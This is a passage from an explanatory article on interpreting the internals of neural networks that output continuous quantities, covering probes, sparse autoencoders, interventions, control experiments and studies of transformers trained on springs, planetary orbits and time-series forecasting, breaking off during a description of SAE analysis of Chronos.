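# Interpreting the internals of AI models that output continuous quantities

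## How to look inside a model whose output is a number

Many neural networks output quantities instead of sentences, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the pressure on a wing or the angle at which a car should turn its wheels. Developers can compare such a number with what later happened without knowing how the network arrived at it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers began with image models and then turned mostly to language models, so many of the field's practices assume that the output is words. They came late to models with continuous output (a temperature, a force, a whole field of wind speeds). Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found almost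 no earlier use of the newer interpretability tools on transformers that forecast time series.

A forecasting model predicts future values from past ones. If it predicts an evening peak in electricity demand of 39.2 gigawatts and the true peak is 40, the forecast is only 2% low, but the grid operator is short by 800 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power-station unit. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, list energy dispatch, industrial operations and environmental monitoring among the areas where decisions depend on such forecasts.

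A simulator, or surrogate, is a learned model that stands in for a slower physical simulation. It predicts the state of a system, such as a fluid, one time step ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, produces its forecasts this way. Even an error too small to notice in one step carries into every later step.

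A controller turns sensor readings into movement. If it holds a car's heading one degree off for 100 metres, the car ends up about 1.75 metres to the side, half the width of a typical lane. A wrong number may be harder to spot than a wrong word, because a heading of 91 degrees looks ordinary even when 90 was right.

### Hidden states and the forms of output

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new lists on. A hidden state is the list that the network holds at one layer for one position in the input. Positions vary by model, and in PatchTST, the forecaster that Yıldırım studied, each position is a short stretch of time called a patch. PatchTST cuts 336 past time steps into overlapping patches of 16 steps, with a new patch starting every 8 steps, and keeps a hidden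 state for each one. It is a transformer, a type of network whose layers exchange information between positions.

The last part of the model, the output head, turns the final hidden state into the reported numbers. The simplest kind does direct regression: it multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix and adds a constant, $\hat y = Wh + c$. PatchTST does this for up to 720 future steps at once. Yıldırım trained it to minimise the mean squared error,

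$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is a predicted value and $y_i$ the true one. The lowest expected squared error comes from predicting the average of the possible outcomes. That suits electricity demand. It suits driving badly: if half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it.

Other output heads avoid the averaging. Some divide the range of possible values into numbered bins and give each bin a probability, much as a language model does for each possible next word. Some models in Chronos, Amazon's family of forecasting models, work this way. The usual training loss for bins doesn't account for distance, so it penalises probability placed one bin away from the truth as much as probability placed a hundred bins away. The model has to learn from data that neighbouring bins represent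 similar values.

Many driving planners score a list of candidate paths and pick the best. A small change to the hidden state may alter every score, but the output stays the same until a different path scores highest, then jumps to that path. An experimenter who looks only at the chosen path will miss most of the change's effect.

Many robot models use denoising instead. They start from random numbers in place of a sequence of movements and correct them over several steps, in the simplest version by

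$$a_{k-1} = a_k - \eta_k\, g(a_k, h, k),$$

where $a_k$ is the action with $k$ steps still to go, $g$ the correction that the network computes from the hidden state $h$, and $\eta_k$ the step size. The same part of the network runs many times for one movement, so an experiment on its insides must specify at which of those steps it interferes.

When a model gives a distribution instead of one number, mean squared error ignores the spread. Forecasters then often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(x)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and $y$ is what happened,

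$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and the units are those of the quantity itself. Take a forecast that gives 18 °C and 22 °C equal chances, on a day that turns out at 20 °C. The average distance from the truth is 2, the average distance between two draws is also 2, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1 °C. A forecast of 22 °C with full confidence scores 2 °C, since for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

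### What a probe can read and the output can ignore

Researchers can examine hidden states with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from them. A linear probe computes $\hat q = w^\top h + c$. The researcher fits $w$ and $c$ on inputs for which the quantity $q$, such as wind speed, is known, then tests the probe on new inputs. If the probe predicts well, the hidden states contain the quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

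Whether the model uses it is another matter, and a model small enough for pencil and paper shows why. Let the hidden state have two entries, $(a, b)$, and let the output head compute

$$y = 3a - b + 2.$$

For the state (2, 1), the output is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7. Moving the state by 0.5 along the direction (1, 0) gives (2.5, 1), with output 8.5. Moving it from (2, 1) along (1, 3) to (3, 4) leaves the output at 9 − 4 + 2 = 7. Moving any distance along (1, 3) gives the same result, because each step of (1, 3) adds 3 through $a$ and subtracts 3 through $b$.

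Suppose that earlier layers have stored the air's humidity along (1, 3). The probe $q = (a+3b)/10$ recovers it without error, giving 0.5 for (2, 1) and 1.5 for (3, 4). A researcher could publish a perfect decoding score for humidity even if the model's output does not depend on the stored value. A careless intervention along (1, 0) would be even more misleading, because it raises the probe's reading and the output together, which would seem to prove that humidity drives the forecast.

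In a deep network, one layer may use a direction that another ignores, so the test has to run through the rest of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Linear probes can also mislead by scoring poorly when the information is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two on-off properties, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are each rarely on and share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A linear probe can never explain more than half the variance of either property, however rare they are. But a decoder that maps positive values to $f_1$ and negative values to $f_2$ is right except when both are on at once.

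Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from weakest to strongest. The first is that some decoder can extract information about the feature, and the second is that a specified kind of decoder can do so to a specified accuracy. The third is that the feature's actual direction has been recovered. The fourth is that a reconstruction can replace the hidden state without changing the model's behaviour, and the fifth is that intervening on the feature changes the output through the claimed pathway. The sixth is that the account predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. A probe score alone can support only claims at the first two levels.

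### Splitting a hidden state into features

A probe can detect only the quantities its designer chose to look for. To find others, researchers try to break hidden states into parts. The individual entries of a hidden state don't work well as parts because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than a hidden state has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

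A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo this. It rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The widely used TopK version, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested at scale, has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), with $x$ for the hidden state, they are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

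The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from $x$ and computes one activation for each of the $n$ features in the dictionary, where $n$ is usually many times the number of entries in $x$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$, the squared norm of the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$.

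An SAE can have a small error and still miss the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial hidden states of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. This is a concern for anyone studying rare failures, because such a dictionary would tend to leave out rare conditions.

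Training an SAE on reconstruction also rewards it for representing directions along which hidden states vary a lot, whether or not the output depends on them. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues on a language model in which the direction of highest variance had no effect on behaviour beyond the first position. A standard SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

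### Changing the hidden state

Only an intervention can test whether the model uses a feature. Ablation removes a feature or component and measures how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this: setting the value to zero, to its mean, to a random value, or to its value on another input. The choice matters a good deal when the output is a number. In the small model above, setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 7 to 1, a change of 6. If $a$ averages 1.8 over the data, setting it to its mean lowers the output to 6.4, a change of 0.6. The mean is usually the better reference, since a value of zero may never occur in practice.

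For a forecaster, Liu and Xie define the effect of ablating SAE feature $i$ as the average change in forecast error,

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(\hat h^{(-i)}),y) - \ell(f(\hat h),y)\bigr].$$

Here $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state, $\hat h^{(-i)}$ is the same reconstruction without feature $i$, $f$ is the rest of the forecaster and $\ell$ is the error against the true value $y$. Both sides of the comparison use reconstructions, so both include the SAE's error. A further check subtracts the feature's contribution directly from the original hidden state to see whether the forecast shifts in the same way. The paper calls the result a measure of sensitivity and does not call it a causal effect.

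*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting part of a hidden state with the value it had during a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that state carried the relevant information.

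When the output is a number, the effect of copying a value from one run into another is a matter of degree. Suppose a second input produces the state (4, 2) and the output 12. Copying only its $a$ into the first run gives the state (4, 1) and the output 13, which overshoots the target of 12. Copying only its $b$ gives the state (2, 2) and the output 6, which is further from the target than the first run's original output of 7. The two effects, +6 and −1, add up to the full difference of 5 because this output head is linear.

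In a real network, the effects of patching different places separately need not add up to the effect of patching them together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses what patching one place at a time misses. A cubic polynomial in two quantities has ten independent terms. If the connection between the two places is linear apart from a constant, patching them one at a time cannot detect 30% of those terms. With five places, the undetectable share is 71.4%. A study that finds no effect at any single place may therefore have missed an effect that depends on several places together.

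Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha v$, or scales a feature up or down, to shift the output in an intended way. A large $\alpha$ can push the hidden state outside the range the later layers received in training. Cassano and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, examined published methods that use SAE features to steer image generators away from a concept. At typical strengths, between 44.7% and 100% of the altered hidden states had a size outside the normal range. A judging model detected visible defects in 43.1–61% of the images, compared with 1–2% for the unaltered generators. Such defects are easy to see in a picture, but a demand forecast from an equally abnormal hidden state would still look plausible.

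### What changes when the output is not text

Researchers usually name a feature in a language model by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a person, or another language model, what they have in common. Those passages contain words that help describe the feature. The same procedure yields short curves for a forecaster and swirling patches for a fluid model, so somebody has to supply the concepts. Liu and Xie compare each feature's activation with eight patterns, including slope and volatility, that they can compute directly from the raw signal. This replaces a judgement about meaning with a correlation, but it can only find patterns on the list.

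Effects come in physical units, which is mostly an advantage. Studies of language models often measure the difference in score between the right answer and an alternative, which has no meaning outside the model. Steering a weather model might change its forecast by half a degree or three metres per second, and an engineer can say whether that matters. Yıldırım multiplied the activation of single features by five and reported the mean absolute change in the forecast. But nearly every intervention on a continuous model changes the output a little, so a nonzero effect means nothing by itself. It has to be compared with something, such as the model's ordinary error or the effect of an arbitrary change of the same size.

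Errors also accumulate. Suppose that a simulator adds a fresh error of 0.1 at every step and that the flow enlarges existing errors by 10% per step. After $n$ steps the total is

$$e_n = 0.1\cdot\frac{1.1^n-1}{1.1-1},$$

which is about 1.6 after ten steps and 44 after forty. Real flows differ, and errors in them often level off once the prediction has nothing more to do with reality. The arithmetic still matters for interpretability, because an SAE's reconstruction error behaves like any other error. A researcher who replaces hidden states by their reconstructions at every step of a rollout feeds in a new error each time, and a dictionary that looks harmless over one step can ruin the fortieth. Open-loop tests, which compare a model's output with recorded data and never let it affect what happens next, miss this entirely.

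Physical quantities, unlike the next word of an essay, have to obey known laws. If 5 kilograms of water flow into a box each second and 4.8 flow out, the mass inside has to rise by 0.2 kilograms each second. A physical consistency check tests whether predicted fields obey such a law, and it needs no record of what really happened. Researchers can also apply it to an intervention. If steering a "vortex" feature produces a field in which mass vanishes, the steering has broken the simulation rather than just added a vortex. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a wrong prediction can still obey the law, as when a model predicts that a flowing fluid stays still.

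### Three controls

Almost any analysis of hidden states will find something. Three comparisons help separate what a model has learned from what the method would have found anyway.

One control is to push the hidden state the same distance in a random direction. In the two-entry model, a step of length 1 along the most effective direction, (3, −1), changes the output by 3.16. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes it by 2.01 on average, ignoring sign, so an effect of 2 is no evidence that a direction is special. In hidden states with thousands of entries, a random direction usually has less effect, but a large enough push in any direction can disturb the later layers. The comparison therefore needs many random draws of the same length as the real intervention.

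The same control applies to naming features. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single entries in the language model BERT. People saw a common pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for sentences drawn at random.

Korznikov and colleagues extended the idea to whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs on hidden states from Google's Gemma-2-2B while keeping either the feature directions or the encoder weights frozen at, or close to, random values. The frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, where fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, where fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The two kinds of SAE therefore differ little on the scores people usually report. The frozen SAEs still had other parts that could learn, so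 the comparison does not show that dictionaries are worthless. Shi and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which a frozen decoder did markedly worse at controlling one specific, well-understood behaviour with a few edits.

Another control is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with a dictionary of about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds, and TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than an older type did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction whose cosine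 similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features affected both reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. The unstable features still captured some consistent structure, since together they spanned much the same region of the hidden space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Anyone who wants to monitor a deployed forecaster through a single named feature would first need to check that the feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. If it does not, the region may still be worth monitoring.

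The remaining control repeats the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. This control is necessary for probes because random layers already mix their inputs in useful ways. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make the logical AND of every pair of inputs readable without any training.

Comparison with a randomised model is even more important for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. A language model described each sampled feature from the text that activated it, then used the description to judge where the feature was active in other text. In many settings the descriptions worked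 about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The descriptions fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's usual representation in a trained model with fresh random noise, which shows that the test can give low scores.

Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the sparse structure of text. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, and random layers may preserve that sparsity or even sharpen it. However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The result shows a limit of the scores, which rate a detector for a single word as highly as a detector for an idea. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

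Other tests do separate trained from untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies a method that looks for meaning in single entries of the hidden state, without an SAE. In randomly initialised copies of three language models, the method found one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and that one made no sense. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares just one pair of models, a small language model and a random copy of it, using SAEs trained on each by the same recipe. In all ten layers, the trained model's dictionary divided the available dimensions less evenly than it could have, while the random copy's stayed within 1% of the most even arrangement possible. On image models, the result depends on the score used. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that one published measure rated an untrained SAE above the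 trained ones.

None of these experiments used a model that outputs physical quantities, and results from language models may not carry over to such models. Shi and colleagues report a chess experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAE features from a trained network could reconstruct the board position with a score of 0.85, while those from a random network scored 0.01. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games lack the sparse, meaning-aligned structure of text. Data on temperature or flowing water could resemble either text or board games in this respect. A random network that receives a steadily rising curve may well produce hidden states that rise with it, and an SAE trained on those states could then produce an "upward trend" feature that doesn't result from the network's training. Finding out requires running the untrained control on each model and each kind of data.

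## Transformers trained on oscillators and planetary orbits

Physicists have long known the equations for a weight on a spring and a planet circling a star, so researchers know which quantities a good model of either system should compute. For most real data, nobody knows this in advance. Researchers have trained transformers on simulations of both systems and looked for the known quantities. They found good evidence that the transformer trained on springs uses a standard numerical method. The one trained on orbits made nearly perfect forecasts but failed to learn Newton's law of gravity from a modest number of examples.

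### Three ways to predict a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied the harmonic oscillator,

$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0,$$

where $x$ is the position of the weight, each dot stands for a rate of change, $\gamma$ is the damping and $\omega_0$ the natural frequency. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers, on 5,000 simulated series. A model received the position and velocity at equally spaced times and predicted the next pair. The frequency and the time step differed from series to series, so the model had to work out from the earlier points how far the oscillation advances in one step.

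With $v$ for the velocity, the equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot v\end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix}x\\ v\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-\omega_0^2&-2\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods that a transformer might use to get from one state to the next. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by

$$e^{A\Delta t} = I + A\Delta t + \frac{(A\Delta t)^2}{2} + \frac{(A\Delta t)^3}{6} + \dots,$$

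which gives the exact answer for any time step $\Delta t$. The Taylor method stops this sum after a few terms. A linear multistep method combines several earlier states with their rates of change and needs only $A\Delta t$.

Take a spring with no damping, a frequency of 1 and a time step of $\pi/2$, a quarter of a full swing. Then

$$e^{A\Delta t}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\Delta t&\sin\Delta t\\-\sin\Delta t&\cos\Delta t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

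and the state (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). A weight released at position 1 passes through the middle a quarter of a swing later, at full speed in the negative direction. The Taylor method with terms up to the third power gives (−0.23, −0.92). The simplest multistep method, which uses only the current state, gives (1, −1.57), so the weight has picked up too much speed without moving at all. The approximations get much worse as the step grows. After a full swing the weight should be back at (1, 0), and the same Taylor formula puts it at (−18.7, 35.1). The training data included steps of up to a full swing.

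### Four criteria, tuned on a straight line

Each method depends on a quantity that is neither an input nor an output of the model. Kantamneni and colleagues call this quantity an intermediate. It is $A\Delta t$ for the multistep method and $e^{A\Delta t}$ for the exponential method, and they used $(A\Delta t)^3$ to represent the Taylor method. To learn how to recognise when a model uses an intermediate, they first trained another 25 transformers on a simpler task, $y = wx$. Each model receives several pairs of $x$ and $y$ that share one slope $w$, followed by a new $x$, and must predict the matching $y$.

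Even here, a model can be correct without storing $w$. Given the pair (0.2, 0.1) and a new $x$ of 0.6, it could divide 0.1 by 0.2 to get the slope, $w = 0.5$, and multiply that by 0.6 to get 0.3. It could also divide 0.6 by 0.2 to get 3 and multiply that by 0.1, which gives the same answer without computing the slope.

The researchers settled on four criteria:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the hidden states. Larger models usually stored $w$ along a single direction, while small ones often did not store it at all. A few stored its square.
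2. Models that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for most of the variance in some hidden state. To measure this, they ran the probe backwards and predicted the hidden state from $w$ and $w^2$.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the model changes the output as the method predicts. They replaced a hidden state with the one that the backward probe gives for a slope of 0.5, then checked whether the model's answers followed that slope.

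Kantamneni and colleagues count the third criterion as weak causal evidence because a model is unlikely to devote a whole hidden state to a by-product. That seems generous, since the test changes nothing in the model and so shows only a correlation. The fourth criterion requires intervening in the model and is much harder to meet. The intervention worked fully in 4 of the 25 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. Models that stored the square of the slope sometimes answered as if the slope were −0.5 instead of 0.5, since both have the same square.

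### The evidence for the matrix exponential

For undamped springs, the matrix exponential scored best on every criterion. The probe and variance scores below are the best among the 25 models.

| Test on undamped springs | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score ($R^2$, the share of variance explained) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of probe score with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
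| Share of a hidden state's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still beat a weak baseline that always predicts the average of the data. More convincingly, the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two intermediates.

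The researchers also rebuilt the hidden state for a different time step. In the example above, inserting the matrix for $\Delta t = \pi$ should change the output from (0, −1) to (−1, 0), even though the inputs still show quarter swings. The models' outputs followed such changes best when the researchers made the changes through the matrix exponential.

Probes also recovered the other two intermediates with respectable scores. To find out why, the researchers built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes recovered the other two intermediates from these about as well as from the real models, so those intermediates may be by-products of the matrix exponential. The experiments do not rule out that the models also use a second method.

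The evidence for the exponential was much weaker for damped springs. The exponential's first three scores fell to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Yet transformers trained only on springs that swing before they settle could also predict springs damped so heavily that they never swing. The transformers had learned something fairly general, but none of the three candidate methods describes it well. They may have used a different method, since the damped data used shorter time steps, at which cruder methods are accurate enough.

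One method a transformer could use is to predict the next position from the last two, $x_{n+1} = a_1x_n + a_2x_{n-1}$, which is exact for a damped spring. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can do this. A head takes a weighted average of past values, with positive weights, and multiplies the result by one number, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ must have the same sign. With a stiff spring they were −0.4352 and −0.9802, and the head reproduced the oscillation. With a spring a quarter as stiff, $a_1$ became positive while $a_2$ stayed negative, and the head missed the natural frequency. Using two heads fixed this.

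### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also covered many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned this law or only how to predict orbits.

The researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, but no velocities or masses. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the model predicted the next bin. Its forecasts had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the squared error from repeating the last known position.

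Vafa and colleagues did not look inside the model. They developed an inductive bias probe, which despite its name is a test of behaviour. Inductive bias here means the kind of rule that a model tends to adopt when it has to generalise from a few examples. For orbits, the test runs as follows:

1. Define the state that should determine everything, in this case the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
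2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the target is a different weighted sum of the entries in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, and collect all the copies' predictions for the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, compute
$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\bigr],$$
where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike.
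5. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and plot one set of results against the other.

If two inputs have almost the same state, any smooth function of the state gives them almost the same value, so a copy that predicts 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other has generalised by some other rule. A model that generalises from the Newtonian state would produce points along the plot's 45-degree line. The orbit model's points lay well away from that line. The model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

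### Five laws of gravity

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on force itself. Newton's law gives its strength as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two masses, $r$ for the distance and $G$ for a constant. In one test the model learned from the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. In another it learned the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for a formula in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ that fitted the model's predictions.

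The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of test data, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain distance. When the researchers ran the search on predictions from an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states, it found the correct law all five times.

That comparison shows that the search works on good predictions, but not that the transformer contains five laws. A program that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials may well fit a new formula to each sample of bad predictions, even if one fixed rule produced them all. Vafa and colleagues conclude, with some care, that the model extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws".

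Another doubt is that a light planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so it can't be inferred from a list of positions, yet the force is proportional to it. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data, which leaves only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. That model did no better on the inductive bias probe, and the formula the search fitted to its predictions was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

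### Why both results can hold

An undamped spring is easier to learn than an orbit. For a fixed frequency and time step, the same 2×2 matrix maps each state to the next, so a model can infer the matrix from the early points and apply it repeatedly. Gravity is nonlinear because the force varies with the inverse square of the distance, so no single matrix works for a whole orbit. The spring models also received exact positions and velocities, while the orbit model received only binned positions.

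The tests also differed, since Kantamneni and colleagues examined how a model does the task it was trained for, while Vafa and colleagues measured how it learns a new one. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built an extreme case for a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. Their model's hidden state was the true physical state, but they added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while long-range predictions and the controller's performance got worse.

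The two findings are also more similar than they look. The spring's force law is in the matrix $A$, whose entry $-\omega_0^2$ gives the pull per unit of distance. The matrix exponential is the solution to the equation of motion over one time step. The transformers represented this solution best, and their task did not include predicting the force. In both experiments, the models learned to predict motion, but there is little evidence that either kind computed the force that causes it.

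### Retraining the model to find forces

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the orbit result addressed whether models had made the leap from predictions to world models so far, not whether they could. Two replies from 2026 changed the training to see whether forces would then appear.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed the failure to the binning of coordinates, since a model has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' learned representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute accurate distances or an inverse-square force. But binning can't be the whole explanation, because the same model predicts orbits almost perfectly, and its later layers must somehow handle small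 differences in position to do that.

Liu and colleagues then trained new models on the coordinates themselves. At first, the rollouts had planets falling into the sun or flying off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and at every training set size the new models then forecast better than models that used binned coordinates.

Models given 100 past positions still did not fully represent force. Probes recovered it with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, compared with about 0.998 for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. When the researchers cut the input to the last two positions, probes recovered force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. They call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian models made better long forecasts, so a developer who selects for accuracy would end up with a Keplerian model.

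Their planets were simpler than the original ones. The star had the same pull in every example, and the force depended only on the planet's position. They also relied on linear probes without interventions, and some of the score for force may be plain arithmetic. For three successive positions $r_{n-1}$, $r_n$ and $r_{n+1}$,

$$\frac{r_{n+1}-2r_n+r_{n-1}}{\Delta t^2}\approx\ddot r,$$

and acceleration is force divided by mass. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, this gives 0.997 where the true value is 1. A hidden state that contains the last two positions and a good prediction of the next one would therefore let a linear probe read off the components of the force, even if the network never used force to make the prediction. An intervention like the fourth criterion for the spring could separate the two cases.

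A two-position memory is not a practical design. Liu (2026), in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, suggests making some attention heads local without putting a hard limit on how far back the whole model can look.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long input. They trained models of about the original size on 100,000 simulated orbits, with various kinds of physical guidance, then fine-tuned each on 25 force values per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by their cosine with the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement. The plain model averaged 0.337, and the best of nine versions reached 0.544, the cosine of 57 degrees. That version predicted movement relative to the star, and an extra training term made it learn how a planet's hidden state changes as the planet moves. It beat the plain model on 13 of 16 test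 orbits, but the comparison used only one random seed per version.

Here too, models with better forecasts did not always learn forces better. In the main comparison, the version with the most accurate forecasts computed them partly from the distances and relative motions between bodies. Its squared position error was less than half that of the version that learned force directions best.

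## Searching for features in time-series forecasters

Nobody has an equation for next week's electricity demand, so researchers who examine a forecaster don't have a list of quantities to look for, as they did with springs and orbits. In 2026 several groups turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find features without such a list, but their results conflict. In a large pretrained forecaster, every feature that one researcher removed seemed to damage the forecasts, though this result may come largely from the choice of baseline. Another researcher found that changing features had little effect and saw no sign of superposition, but studied only small forecasters trained on one dataset each.

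### Removing features from Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) studied Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter member of the Chronos family. The model rescales a series and sorts each value into one of 4,096 bins. Its 24 encoder layers process the past values, and its 24 decoder layers then produce the forecast bin by bin, using the encoder's output through cross-attention. Mishra trained SAEs at six points, numbering layers from 0: encoder layers 5, 11 and 23, decoder layers 11 and 23, and the cross-attention output at decoder layer 11. Each SAE had 8,192 features for hidden states of 1,024 numbers and kept the 64 largest activations.

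To label the features, Mishra ran the model on artificial series with known trends, seasonal cycles, frequencies, noise and level shifts (sudden jumps to a new average). Mishra labelled each feature with the property that correlated most strongly with its activation, and left it unlabelled if every correlation was weak. Of the 49,152 features, 82.8% stayed unlabelled.

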